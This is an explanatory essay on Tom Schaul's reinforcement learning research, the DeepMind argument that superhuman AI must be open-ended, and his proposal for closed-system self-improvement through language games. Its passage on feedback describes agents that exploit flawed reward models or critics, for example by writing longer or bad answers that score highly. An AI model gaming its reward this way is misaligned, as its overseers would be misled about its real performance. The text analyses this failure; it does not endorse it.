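# Tom Schaul on open-endedness as a route to artificial superhuman intelligence

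## Tom Schaul's career and research in reinforcement learning

Tom Schaul is a computer scientist at Google DeepMind in London. He works on reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by acting and collecting rewards. Among researchers, he is best known for prioritized experience replay, a method for choosing which past experiences a learner should revisit. In 2024 he and seven co-authors argued that any artificial superhuman intelligence must be open-ended, meaning roughly that it must keep producing things that are new to an observer and that the observer can still learn from. Later that year he published a solo paper proposing AI systems that improve themselves through language. Much of the thinking behind the two papers goes back to research he began around 2008.

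Schaul grew up in Luxembourg and studied computer science in Switzerland, earning a master's degree in 2005 from EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne. He did his doctoral research at IDSIA, an AI laboratory near Lugano, under Jürgen Schmidhuber, who had been writing about artificial curiosity since around 1990. He received his doctorate from TU Munich for a thesis on search methods, *Studies in Continuous Black-box Optimization* (2011). He then spent two years as a postdoc with Yann LeCun at New York University before moving to DeepMind. His website lists him as a senior staff research scientist, and his page in the dblp bibliography, *Tom Schaul*, also lists him at Google DeepMind. Some of his regular collaborators have left. David Silver, a co-author on many of his papers, founded the start-up Ineffable Intelligence in 2026. In *Fortune*, Kahn (2026) named seven cofounders, including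 Schaul's past co-authors Wojciech Czarnecki and Junhyuk Oh, but not Schaul himself.

### Rewards, values and prediction errors

A reinforcement learning agent observes the state of its environment, picks an action, and gets back a reward (a single number) along with the next state. Nobody tells it which action would have been best. Its policy is the rule, usually with some randomness in it, that turns states into actions, and it looks for a policy that earns as much reward as possible over time. Hessel, Modayil and colleagues (2017), in *Rainbow*, a paper with Schaul among its ten authors, express that total as a discounted return:

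$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. At their setting of 0.99, a reward delayed by a hundred steps counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one.

Many of Schaul's agents do not learn a policy directly. They learn a value function $q(s,a)$, an estimate of the return to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and then mostly take whichever action has the highest estimate. What drives the learning is a prediction error, in full the temporal-difference error:

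$$\delta = R + \gamma \max_{a'} q(s',a') - q(s,a)$$

Suppose an agent values a move at 10 points. It makes the move, collects 2 points, and lands in a state whose best action it values at 11. Ignoring the discount, the move now looks worth 2 + 11 = 13 points, so the error is 3 and the agent raises its estimate. This kind of learning can be unstable partly because the correction depends on another estimate, which may also be wrong.

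DeepMind's Deep Q-Network (DQN) used a neural network to represent such a value function and learned to play Atari games from screen pixels. It stored its last million transitions, each a single step of experience (state, action, reward, next state), and trained on random samples of them, a technique called experience replay.

Some agents also need an opponent. In self-play, an agent trains against itself or its earlier versions, so its opponent gets stronger as it improves. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go this way, without training on human games.

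Foundation models are large models, such as the language models behind chatbots, that developers train on broad data and can then adapt to many tasks. They come from a different tradition than reinforcement learning, which developers usually apply late in training, with rewards from human preferences or from automatic checks, such as whether a mathematical answer is right. Artificial superhuman intelligence (ASI) means AI that performs a wide range of tasks at a level no human can match. AlphaZero is far better than any human at chess, but its range of tasks is far too narrow for it to count as ASI.

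### Choosing what to learn from

An agent that gathers its own experience has to decide which experience to seek. Surprise is a bad guide, because the static on an untuned television is unpredictable but the agent can learn nothing from it. In *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), Schmidhuber proposed rewarding an agent for improving its ability to compress what it has seen. A learner that finds a regularity in its data can store the data in less space. Static can't be compressed and a blank screen is fully compressed from the start, so neither produces reward for long. The reward therefore favors data with regularities that the agent can learn but hasn't learned yet.

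Schaul worked on two versions of this idea as a doctoral student. In *Coherence Progress*, Schaul, Pape and colleagues (2011) measured how much a new observation increases the coherence of everything seen so far, using a given compressor. Roughly, a new file is interesting if it shares structure with the old ones. This measure works with a fixed compressor, even an off-the-shelf one, so it is far easier to compute than Schmidhuber's, which needs a compressor that keeps learning.

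The other version, *Curiosity-Driven Optimization*, dealt with searches in which each trial takes substantial resources, such as a long simulation of a candidate design. Schaul, Sun and colleagues (2011) fitted a statistical model to the trials so far and used it to estimate how good each untested candidate would be and how much they would learn from testing it. They kept the candidates that no other candidate beat on both counts, which could include a mediocre design in an unexplored region.

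Work on the compression idea has continued. In 2026, *Position: Interestingness is an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, a paper from the same school, argued on theoretical grounds that past compression progress can signal future discovery, though the result is sensitive to its assumptions.

#### Prioritized replay

At DeepMind, Schaul worked on a more modest version of the same question. DQN replayed its memories uniformly at random, so a rare success was no more likely to be replayed than the thousandth identical failure. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (Schaul, Quan and colleagues, 2015), presented at ICLR in 2016, uses a toy problem to show how this slows learning. The agent faces a chain of $n$ states, each with one right and one wrong action, and any wrong action ends the attempt. An agent acting at random reaches the reward with probability $2^{-n}$, which for 16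 states is one attempt in 65,536. Schaul and his colleagues gave one learner an oracle that always picked the memory whose replay would most reduce the overall error. That learner improved exponentially faster than one with uniform replay.

No real agent has that oracle. As a stand-in for learning progress, meaning how much the agent would improve from replaying a memory, Schaul and colleagues used the size of its last prediction error. Each memory $i$ gets a priority $p_i$ equal to $|\delta_i|$ plus a tiny constant, and the agent draws it with probability

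$$P(i) = \frac{p_i^{\alpha}}{\sum_k p_k^{\alpha}}$$

The exponent $\alpha$ sets how strongly the errors affect the replay probabilities. If two memories have errors 4 and 1 and $\alpha = 0.5$, their square roots are 2 and 1, so the agent replays the memories with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3, ignoring the tiny constant. With $\alpha = 0$ the probabilities are equal, and with $\alpha = 1$ they are 4/5 and 1/5. An agent that always chose the largest error would keep replaying a small set of memories and overfit to them, though the method would be simpler.

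Uneven sampling also distorts the averages that the value function is supposed to learn. The method corrects this by shrinking the updates for memories that come up often, using weights proportional to $1/P(i)$ when the correction is at full strength. In the example, the memory with error 4 comes up twice as often, and each of its updates counts half as much. This restores the right average. Uneven sampling still helps because the agent takes many small steps on its worst predictions instead of a few large ones, which suits neural networks, and because the method applies the full correction only towards the end of training.

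Adding prioritized replay to DQN improved its score on 41 of 49 Atari games and raised the median from 48% to 106%, on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is a human expert. Adding it to Double DQN, a stronger baseline, raised the median over 57 games from 111% to 128% and made learning about twice as fast.

Two years later Hessel and colleagues combined six improvements to DQN in a single agent, Rainbow, and then tested removing them one at a time. Performance fell most without prioritized replay or multi-step learning (which uses several future rewards before relying on an estimate). The full agent beat each of those two versions on 53 of the 57 games.

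Prioritized replay does not help in every setting. In *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019), an agent built on Rainbow did worse with it on four of ten games, including three that had benefited in the original study. The agent learned values for many time horizons at once and set priorities by averaging their errors, which may have caused the drop.

A deeper weakness, which Schaul and colleagues pointed out themselves, is that a large error may come from noise. If a reward depends on a coin toss, the error never goes away, and the agent keeps replaying a memory it can't learn anything more from. This is the same problem as the television static. The researchers tried ranking memories by the change in their error instead, which is closer to learning progress, and found no benefit. But Atari games are nearly deterministic, so they are a poor test of this method.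 Noise like the coin toss shows why the definition of open-endedness that Schaul later co-wrote requires learnability as well as novelty.

Prioritized replay is a standard tool for value-based agents but is not much used at the frontier. The textbook-style survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still teaches Rainbow, mostly to show that different improvements fix different failures, and recommends prioritized replay where rare events matter, such as rare violations in a network or a drone controller. Developers of language models mostly use policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly from freshly generated answers and keep little or no long-term memory of old ones. These developers have to select prompts instead of past experiences. If a method scores several answers to a prompt against their average, a prompt that the model always gets right or always gets wrong provides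 no signal, so developers often filter such prompts out.

#### From memories to behaviour and datasets

The replay paper ended with suggestions, and Schaul returned to two of them. One was to use information about which memories had proved useful to guide the agent's exploration. In *Adapting Behaviour for Learning Progress*, a 2020 workshop paper, he and six colleagues let a bandit algorithm (a method that tries several options and shifts towards those that give the best results) choose how the agent should behave in each episode, for example how randomly to act. It did about as well on Atari as tuning the settings for every game, with a fraction of the computation. After some experimentation, the group settled for using the episode's score as a proxy for learning progress, which the bandit did not measure.

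The other suggestion was to apply priorities to fixed datasets. Schaul and colleagues had tried this on images of handwritten digits after deleting 99% of the training examples of half the digits. Sampling by error, without using any information about the imbalance, came close to the accuracy of a network trained with a correction for it. DataRater (2025), on which Schaul is the ninth of twelve authors, applies the idea to foundation models. A network scores each piece of training text, a second model trains on the text weighted by those scores, and the researchers measure that model's error on held-out data. They then differentiate through the training process to find how changing the scores would reduce that error. Filtering with the resulting scores made training substantially more efficient across several model sizes.

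DataRater is closer to the 2015 oracle than prioritized replay was, because it estimates how data affects learning and not just the current error. It also depends on people to choose the held-out data, and so to decide what the model should get better at.

### Pursuing many goals

An ordinary value function applies to only one goal. If the reward changes, the agent has to start again, which is impractical for an agent meant to keep taking on new tasks. In 2015 Schaul, Dan Horgan, Karol Gregor and Silver proposed universal value function approximators, which take the goal as an additional input. The function $V(s, g)$ estimates how well the agent will do from state $s$ if it is trying to reach $g$.

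One way to train such a function starts from a table of known values, with a row for each state and a column for each goal. The method factorizes the table into a short vector for each state and each goal, so that the product of a state's vector and a goal's vector recovers the value. Two neural networks then learn to produce these vectors from descriptions of the state and the goal. They can therefore be used to estimate values for goals that were not in the table, though the quality of the estimates depends on whether the new goals resemble the old ones.

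Successor features, which André Barreto, Schaul and others introduced in 2016, get their flexibility by splitting the value in two. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features of what happens, say apples eaten, coins found and collisions. For a given policy the agent learns how much of each feature to expect in future, a vector $\psi(s,a)$, and the value for any weights $w$ is then

$$q(s,a) = \psi(s,a)^{\top} w$$

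If the agent expects 3 apples, 5 coins and 1 collision, a task with a reward of 1 per apple and −2 per collision has a value of $3 - 2 = 1$. If the task rewards coins instead of apples, the value becomes $5 - 2 = 3$, with no further learning. An agent with several old policies can evaluate all of them on the new task and, at each step, take the action with the highest estimated value under any of them. Barreto and his co-authors proved that, with exact values, the resulting policy is never worse than the best of the old ones. However, the agent can't account for rewards that depend on something outside its list of features.

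Schaul and his colleagues later merged the two approaches in universal successor features approximators. Unicorn, which Daniel Mankowitz, Schaul and others presented in 2018, used goal-conditioned values in a three-dimensional world where some tasks depend on others, so that an agent needs a key before it can use a door. It learned about all its goals in parallel from one stream of experience. If the agent passes the door while looking for a key, it updates its estimates for both goals.

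### Search by variation

Gradient-based learning requires information about how a small change to the parameters affects the result. Often this information is unavailable, and one can only try a candidate and see how it scores. Wierstra, Schaul and colleagues (2014) describe this black-box setting in the journal version of their work on natural evolution strategies, the main subject of Schaul's doctoral years. *Natural Evolution Strategies* (Wierstra, Schaul and colleagues, 2011), the earlier version, has the same central idea of keeping a probability distribution over candidates and moving it towards better expected scores.

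Write $f(z)$ for the score of candidate $z$ and $\pi(z\,|\,\theta)$ for the distribution, with parameters $\theta$. The gradient of the expected score $J(\theta)$ is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[ f(z)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi(z\,|\,\theta) \right]$$

which the algorithm estimates by averaging over a batch of samples. It never needs the gradient of $f$. The natural gradient multiplies this by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix $F$, which measures how much the distribution itself changes when its parameters change:

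$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\, F^{-1} \nabla_\theta J$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. A one-dimensional case shows what $F$ is for. Let the distribution be a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$, and draw two candidates, one at $\mu + \sigma$ with score 3 and one at $\mu - \sigma$ with score 1. The plain gradient for the mean comes to $1/\sigma$, so the steps blow up just as the search narrows in on a solution. Here $F^{-1}$ is $\sigma^2$, and the natural gradient is $\sigma$: a wide search takes long steps and a narrow one takes short steps.

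Schaul has also worked on meta-learning, in which the learning procedure is itself learned. In 2023 Robert Lange, Schaul and others replaced the hand-written update rule of an evolution strategy with a small neural network tuned by an outer evolutionary search. The resulting rule also worked on problems very different from those used for tuning, although people still chose the problems and the measure of success.

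### Games as tests, and why learning stalls

Schaul has used games in nearly all of this work, partly for convenience and partly on principle. In *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011), Schaul, Julian Togelius and Schmidhuber started from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of universal intelligence, which averages an agent's performance over all computable environments. No computer can calculate that average, so they proposed a practical substitute, which is to sample games from a suitable description language and give the agent limited time on each. Schaul then wrote such a language, the video game description language, which specifies a simple arcade game by its objects, its map, what happens when objects collide, and how the game ends. The General Video Game Playing Competition of 2014 used it to test programs on games their programmers had never seen.

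StarCraft II, a strategy game with hidden information and long matches, tested depth rather than breadth. When Schaul and a large group from DeepMind and Blizzard, the game's maker, released it as a research environment in 2017, their baseline agents made no significant progress on the full game. Two years later AlphaStar, which Schaul developed with many others, ranked above 99.8% of officially ranked human players. It first imitated human games and then trained in a league, an extended form of self-play that includes agents whose only role is to find the weaknesses of others. The league addresses a problem with plain self-play, where each new strategy can beat the last but lose to an older one.

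In 2019, Schaul, Diana Borsa, Joseph Modayil and Razvan Pascanu studied ray interference, one reason agents often stop improving long before they run out of things to learn. Because an agent's behaviour determines its data, an agent that is already decent at one part of a task collects plenty of useful experience there and little elsewhere. A single network handles both parts, so progress on the first can hold back the second. Performance then rises in steps, and the long plateaus between them do not prove that learning is over. The agent learns one thing at a time, even where learning several together would be faster.

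In 2022, Schaul, Barreto, John Quan and Georg Ostrovski found that in agents like DQN, the preferred action changes in a large fraction of states within a handful of updates, much faster than the agent's performance does. They called this policy churn and hypothesized that it helps, though one would expect it to be harmful, because an agent whose preferred actions keep changing also keeps trying new things. They also hypothesized that the randomness engineers deliberately add for exploration matters less than engineers had assumed.

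Schaul's other co-authored work covers much of deep reinforcement learning. Dueling networks separate the value of a state from the relative merit of each action, though Hessel and colleagues found no significant overall drop in performance when they removed this part from Rainbow. UNREAL adds side tasks, such as learning to change what is on the screen, that give an agent something to learn from when rewards are rare. The Predictron learns an abstract model for planning, FeUdal Networks let one part of an agent set goals for another, and Policy Evaluation Networks estimate how well a policy will do from a description of it. He also worked on learning from human demonstrations, on neural networks that act as optimizers for other networks, on learning rates that adjust themselves (with LeCun), and on PyBrain, an early machine learning library. In 2018 he was the first author of a list of open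 problems in continual learning, which concerns agents that keep learning for as long as they run. He and nine others drew up the list at a workshop in Barbados.

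## The definition of open-endedness and the case that superhuman AI needs it

Schaul's agents mostly learned from games written by people, and an agent can learn only so much from any one game. In 2024 he joined a group at Google DeepMind that asked how a system could keep producing new things indefinitely. In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) formally defined such systems and argued that any artificial superhuman intelligence must be one. Edward Hughes and Michael Dennis led the work and Schaul is the seventh of eight authors, so the claims are the group's and not his in particular.

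### Novelty and learnability

The term "open-ended" comes from research on artificial life, where people tried to replicate the way evolution keeps producing new kinds of organisms. The group wanted a measurable definition that applies to any system. Their informal example is a student who reads another lab's papers. The student finds the work novel if there is always a later paper that would be more surprising, given what the student knows now. The student finds it learnable if reading the earlier papers helps to predict the later ones.

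The formal version has a system that produces a sequence of artifacts $X_1, X_2, \dots$, which can be anything an observer can examine, such as designs, proofs or trained policies. After seeing the first $t$ artifacts, the observer uses a statistical model to predict some later artifact $X_T$. The loss $\ell(t,T)$ measures how wrong the prediction is. The system is novel if

$$\forall t,\ \forall T > t,\ \exists T' > T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

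In other words, if we freeze the observer's knowledge at any moment and pick any future artifact, there is another one further off that the observer would predict even less well. (The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over any randomness in the artifacts.) The system is learnable if

$$\forall T,\ \forall t < T,\ \forall t' \in (t, T):\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

so that seeing more of the past always makes a given artifact easier to predict. A system is open-ended for an observer if and only if it meets both conditions.

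The definition doesn't use the word "interesting" because the loss captures what interests the observer. For example, a student who cares about methods but not fonts has a loss that ignores fonts. The observer must fix the loss before knowing anything about the system. Otherwise, the observer could discard the artifacts, invent better ones and credit the system with them. Hughes and colleagues also give a second version that replaces the loss with the number of bits needed to encode an artifact. This version is closely related to the coherence progress Schaul had worked on as a student.

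A television showing static fails the definition on either novelty or learnability, depending on whether the channel changes. If every frame is a random draw from the same distribution, the observer can gradually learn that distribution, and after that nothing is new except unpredictable noise. (By the formula, novelty fails even earlier, because frames from one distribution are all equally hard to predict from a given state of knowledge, so no later frame is harder than the one before.) If a remote control keeps switching the television to an arbitrary new distribution, each switch may be a surprise, but the old channels carry no information about the next one. A longer history therefore doesn't help the observer predict it, and the system isn't learnable.

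### How long it lasts

Observation time is limited, so the group add a time horizon $\tau$. A system is finitely open-ended if it meets the conditions up to $\tau$ and infinitely open-ended if it meets them on any timescale. The limit may come from the observer. Someone who reads ever harder Wikipedia articles will keep finding them new and understanding them better only until their memory is full. For example, a reader who has forgotten what a derivative is will find the article on the chain rule harder to understand.

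More often the limit comes from the system. The group's best-known positive example is AlphaGo, the predecessor of AlphaZero, where the artifacts are the successive policies produced during training. These policies make moves that human professionals would consider unlikely, and they win. People who study AlphaGo's play get better results against it, and then further training produces policies that beat them again. But Go has finitely many positions, so the novelty must eventually run out, and an observer who already knew perfect play would find none. The definition also doesn't guarantee that a system explores its whole domain. Other researchers found strategies that defeat copies of AlphaZero and are simple enough for amateurs to learn.

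AdA, a DeepMind agent from 2023, learns tasks in a simulated 3D world with 25 billion task variants. The training process favors tasks the agent can learn the most from, so its skills build up in an order a human can follow. Novelty starts to fade after about a month of training. A larger agent or more tasks would make it last longer, but Hughes and colleagues think AdA would almost certainly stop being open-ended if the same setup were run with ten times the computation.

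POET (2019) evolves the environments along with the agents. It makes small changes to obstacle courses, keeps the challenging ones, and occasionally moves an agent from one course to another. Some agents eventually solve courses that no agent could learn by training on them directly. The changes are unpredictable, which provides novelty, and small, which provides learnability. POET too will stop producing anything new once its agents can handle every terrain that its terrain encoding can represent.

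Foundation models are not open-ended under this definition. A model learns from a fixed dataset, so its training data must have a learnable distribution, and an observer who has learned the same distribution will stop being surprised, as with the unchanging static. This conclusion holds only for observers who can model the training data, which no human can do. The group responds that the models' limits become apparent when the subject is narrow enough, and cites studies from 2023 and 2024 in which language models planned badly, though that evidence is now dated. The group also grants that developers retrain models on new data, and that a model's context (the text it is processing) could in principle let it recombine ideas without end.

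### A sequence that passes too easily

Suppose a system prints 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on, each time halving the distance to 1. The observer isn't very bright and predicts that every future number will equal the last one seen. The error is then

$$\ell(t,T) = 2^{-t} - 2^{-T}$$

After seeing one number, the observer's error on the third is 0.875 − 0.5 = 0.375. After seeing two, it falls to 0.125, so the system is learnable. The system is also novel, because after one number the errors on the second, third and fourth are 0.25, 0.375 and 0.4375, and they keep growing. Both conditions hold forever, so the system is infinitely open-ended, unlike AdA and POET.

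Yet each new number is half as surprising as the one before. After the tenth, all the remaining surprises add up to less than 0.001. An observer who spots the rule predicts every number exactly and finds no novelty.

So the definition sets no minimum on how surprising the artifacts must be, and it doesn't require them to be worth having. The first problem could be fixed by requiring the error on the *next* artifact to stay above some threshold. The second is harder to fix, because the definition can account for worth only through the observer's choice of loss. The example also shows that a system may be judged open-ended as much because the observer is weak as because the system is rich.

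Hughes and colleagues anticipate the objection that their definition is subjective. They reply that once the observer is fixed, whether a system is open-ended has an objective answer, which experimenters can find by testing how well people predict the system. They suggest that language models could also serve as judges. They add that all "reasonable" observers may agree, if "reasonable" means that their predictions approach Solomonoff induction, an idealized method that considers every computable explanation and favors the simple ones. This second reply may undermine the definition. When a computer program generates a sequence without randomness, such a predictor's total error in predicting each next item is finite, however long the sequence runs. Ideal observers might well agree, then, but mainly that few systems stay surprising for long.

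The group also call their own learnability condition strict. A single confusing paper that briefly set the student back would disqualify a lab. A weaker version would only require that more history is unlikely to make predictions worse:

$$\mathbb{P}\left(\ell(t',T) \ge \ell(t,T)\right) < \delta$$

for some small $\delta$, with a similar change to novelty. They compare the variants to the many notions of convergence in mathematics, each useful for something. The halving sequence passes the weaker tests as well.

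Other definitions set different conditions. In 2014 Lisa Soros and Kenneth Stanley gave four necessary conditions for open-ended evolution. Individuals must meet some minimal criterion before they can reproduce, new individuals must create new ways of meeting it, individuals must decide for themselves how to interact with the world, and the way the system represents them must not limit their complexity. These conditions exclude the halving sequence, which has no individuals, but they also exclude any system that doesn't evolve. Olivier Sigaud and colleagues (2023) gave a definition closer to DeepMind's, in which a process is open-ended if, at any time, it will later generate something new from the observer's perspective. As the DeepMind group point out, this doesn't specify what counts as new, so static may qualify.

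David Abel, Schaul and others later argued in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) that whether a system has agency, the capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal, also depends on the reference frame used to measure it.

### The argument

With the definition in place, the group's case goes roughly as follows:

1. An ASI outperforms humans at a wide range of tasks. Humans accumulate knowledge and technology through open-ended invention, so an ASI must be capable of it too.
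2. Training on a fixed body of human data is unlikely to produce this ability efficiently.
3. Open-ended algorithms already exist, but they work only in narrow domains, because in a broad one they can't tell what is worth exploring.
4. Foundation models have absorbed a sense of what humans find interesting, and can provide that guidance.
5. So the fastest path to ASI combines the two.

In principle, someone could collect all the data an ASI would consume into a fixed dataset beforehand. Hughes and colleagues argue only that nobody is likely to do this efficiently. To keep surprising and teaching an observer, a system has to adapt to what it has already produced and to what the observer now believes. Written records are a poor source for learning this, since they mostly contain finished ideas and seldom the false starts that led to them. The group's model for this process is the scientific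 method, in which people form a hypothesis, try to refute it by experiment, and build on the result.

POET can mutate obstacle courses at random because nearly any course is a usable problem. In mathematics, nearly all true statements are of no interest to anyone, so random mutation would rarely produce one worth pursuing. A foundation model such as a language model can instead propose sensible variations on an idea and judge which ones deserve a closer look. This depends on the model's judgment remaining sound on ideas unlike anything in its training data. An open-ended system is supposed to reach such ideas, and the group don't show that the model can judge them well.

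### Four paths

The group sketches four overlapping ways to build such a system. All four have since produced results, but none has yet produced a general open-ended system.

In reinforcement learning, the group suggest giving the agent a proxy observer, a component that stands in for the outside observer and steers the agent towards novel and learnable experience. Simple signals such as prediction error used to play this role, and a foundation model might do it better. In practice, the big gains came without a component that measured novelty. OpenAI's o3 (2025) had about the same pretraining loss as the older GPT-4o, so the two were about equally good at predicting unseen text before any reinforcement learning. But on an index that combines many benchmarks, GPT-4o scored 127 and o3 scored 149. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement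 learning.

A self-improving model evaluates its own work, finds its weaknesses and adapts its training to address them. The closest large-scale example is Anthropic's use of Claude to help develop later versions of Claude. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had between 2021 and 2025. Code volume is a loose measure of progress, and the company acknowledged that no model could yet design and develop its own successor on its own.

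In task generation, the system sets its own problems and keeps them just within its ability. Google DeepMind's SIMA 2 (2025), an agent for 3D virtual worlds, learned new skills in an unfamiliar world from tasks and rewards that the company's Gemini model generated. Language models are now routinely trained on artificial tasks too. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues write in *From AGI to ASI* (2026) that later training stages, which often use synthetic reinforcement learning tasks and carefully selected data, have begun to use as much computation as general pretraining, or more.

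Evolutionary search keeps an archive of candidates, and a language model proposes changes to them. AlphaEvolve, also from Google DeepMind (2025), evolves computer programs this way. It found a method for multiplying 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where Strassen's method from 1969 needs 49, and it improved circuits for Google's chips. This is probably the clearest case of a foundation model guiding an open-ended algorithm to a discovery. But AlphaEvolve works only on problems where someone can write a program to score the candidates.

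### Is it essential?

The first step of the argument goes quickly from how humans make discoveries to what an ASI must be like. Suppose we freeze AlphaGo at the end of its training. It still beats any human professional, but its policy never changes again, so the sequence of policies contains nothing new. The training process was open-ended for a while, but it produced a program that isn't. Perhaps the process that builds an ASI is likewise open-ended and the ASI is not.

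A defender could answer that Go is one narrow task, whereas the tasks of an ASI would include research, and to outdo human scientists it would have to keep making discoveries. I think this is right, but it doesn't require the model itself to keep changing. A model with frozen weights could run experiments, write up the results and consult its notes later, in which case the open-ended system would be the model together with its notes and laboratory. Models already make discoveries by using more computation on a problem after training. Genewein and colleagues mention OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can blow up in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid.

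Another difficulty is that the group's conclusion calls for systems that are open-ended for *humans*, but an ASI might design machines that work well and that no human can learn to understand. It would still be an ASI, because it would perform a wide range of tasks better than any human, but it would not be learnable for us and so would not meet the definition of open-ended for us. Hughes and colleagues see this possibility, and say that a system remains open-ended only while it can "educate" its observers. They regard losing the human observers as a failure, partly for reasons of safety. That is a good reason to build an ASI that we can follow, but it doesn't show that every ASI must be open-ended. The definition also permits the ASI to be its own observer. The claim would then be easier to defend, but it would no longer imply that an ASI is open-ended for humans.

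### Did scaling plateau?

The group also believed that improving foundation models on passive data "by scaling alone will soon plateau" and would not be enough to reach ASI. If they were right, pretraining loss should have stopped falling.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's pretraining losses in December 2026, and the figures appear in 机器之心's Chinese account of the post, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Loss stayed at 0.279 for three successive Claude Sonnet models between June 2024 and February 2025, though these may simply have shared much of their pretraining. By April 2026 it had fallen to 0.250, and an internal model reached 0.225 in November. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found a similar acceleration at OpenAI, where loss had fallen about seven times faster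 since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

So pretraining did not reach a lasting plateau. No leading lab tried scaling *alone*, so we don't know whether that would have led to one. Kaplan credits algorithmic progress with most of the recent growth in capabilities, and most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than $10^{26}$ operations in training. The loss curves also don't show how much of the training text was passive human data and how much came from other models.

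The group's forecast was more accurate about what passive data leaves out. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower pretraining loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902), but 机器之心 gives it a lower capability score (137 against 149). Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on a similar index grew almost twice as fast in the two years to late 2025 as in the two years before, around the time labs turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Models clearly gain something by learning from their own attempts, as the group expected. But a model that practices on a fixed set of problems with known answers is not open-ended, so these gains only partly support the group's case.

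Some of Schaul's colleagues at Google DeepMind still consider scaling a possible route. In *What comes after AGI?*, an essay for the DeepMind Institute, Genewein (2026) lists it first among four paths from human-level AI to ASI, followed by new paradigms, better coordination among agents, and recursive self-improvement. This conflicts with Schaul's argument less than it may seem to. In the longer paper, Genewein and colleagues leave open whether a shortage of human data will stop progress or only slow it. They suggest that simulations, interaction and the models' own improved outputs may supply more data, which would no longer be passive. They also point out that scaling could mean running millions or billions of human-level systems at high speed, which might amount to ASI even if none of them were superhuman individually. If those systems did research together, they could be open-ended in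 the way human science is, without any change in how developers train each model.

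## Schaul's proposal for self-improvement through language games

Hughes and colleagues expected foundation models, which learn mostly from human text, to guide open-ended systems. In *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* (November 2024), Schaul argued that an AI system could improve greatly with no further input from people or the world, provided it meets three conditions. This is a position paper without experiments, and Schaul deliberately ignores near-term feasibility.

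Schaul is interested in the tipping point at which a system drives most of its own improvement and human data, labels and preferences contribute the rest. Few systems did anything like this in 2024. He chose the extreme case, a completely sealed system, because it is the easiest to reason about.

### The agent and the observer

A closed system, in Schaul's sense, receives no information from outside once it has started. The system contains an agent, which takes inputs, produces outputs and changes over time. An observer outside the system measures the agent's performance by watching it or by setting tasks for a copy of it. Because the system is closed, the observer can't send the results back in, so the agent has to learn from proxies for what the observer wants, such as a reward function or a critic inside the system.

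AlphaZero comes close to this. The rules of Go determine who won, the agent generates its own games, and its engineers can measure its strength without telling it the result. Winning is also what the engineers want, so the proxy is nearly perfect.

Schaul calls learning *self-improvement* if the agent's outputs affect what it learns from next, and *recursive* if those outputs return as its own inputs. (Many other writers use "recursive self-improvement" to mean AI that develops better AI.) Language makes recursion easy because an agent can read what it wrote earlier. Schaul calls recursive self-improvement in language *Socratic learning*, after Socrates, who looked for knowledge by questioning people. Schaul asks the reader to imagine a circle of philosophers deliberating undisturbed for millennia, and to consider what they might have worked out by now.

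### Feedback, coverage and scale

The first condition is feedback that carries enough information to learn from and stays aligned with what the observer wants. Reinforcement learning can correct an agent's behaviour but not the feedback itself. If a critic slightly overrates long answers, the agent's answers will get longer, and the system will contain no evidence that the critic is wrong.

Schaul argued that none of the ways of training language models at the time met this condition. Models first learn to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in human text. This objective is hard to cheat because the text supplies the right answer, but predicting what someone would write is different from writing something true or useful, and the objective can't score ideas that go beyond the text. Human preferences are aligned by definition, but every new rating comes from outside the system. Developers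 can instead train a reward model to predict the ratings and include it in the system. The agent may then find bad answers that the reward model scores highly, and the reward model becomes less reliable as the agent's answers become less like the ones people rated.

The second condition is coverage. An agent that generates its own data has to keep generating enough variety in every area the observer cares about, and good feedback doesn't ensure this. In the chain of states from the work on prioritized replay, the reward is exactly right, but an agent acting at random almost never reaches it. Similarly, a critic that can recognize a brilliant proof doesn't help if the agent never writes one.

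The third condition is scale, meaning enough computation and memory. Schaul treats it as a temporary problem, because fairly simple reinforcement learning algorithms have repeatedly solved hard problems once they had enough computation, and available computation keeps growing.

### Many small games

Schaul bases his remedy on language games, a term he borrows from Ludwig Wittgenstein, who held that words get their meaning from how people use them. He defines a language game as a set of rules, expressible in code, for an exchange in language that ends with a score for each player. For example, two players might negotiate how to divide some goods, and each one's score would be the value of its share. The exchange produces data, and the score provides feedback.

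Schaul admits that language games follow from the first two conditions "almost tautologically", since any interactive source of data with usable feedback counts as one. The definition gives a format for solutions but doesn't guarantee a good one, because it also covers cases such as a debate in front of a gullible judge.

Schaul's more substantial idea is to use many games. A single game that rewarded good thinking in general would need a scorer that could judge everything. Narrow games are much easier to score, because a program can add up the value of some goods, run tests on code or check a proof. A meta-game then determines which games the agent plays and learns from. If the system contains a sample of the tasks the observer cares about, that sample can guide the choice. Schaul adds that no single game has to be perfectly aligned, as long as something can filter out those that do more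 harm than good.

This makes each score easier to design, but someone or something still has to judge whether skills at negotiation, proofs and debate together amount to what the observer wants. AlphaZero didn't require this judgment because Go was the whole task.

### Letting the agent run the process

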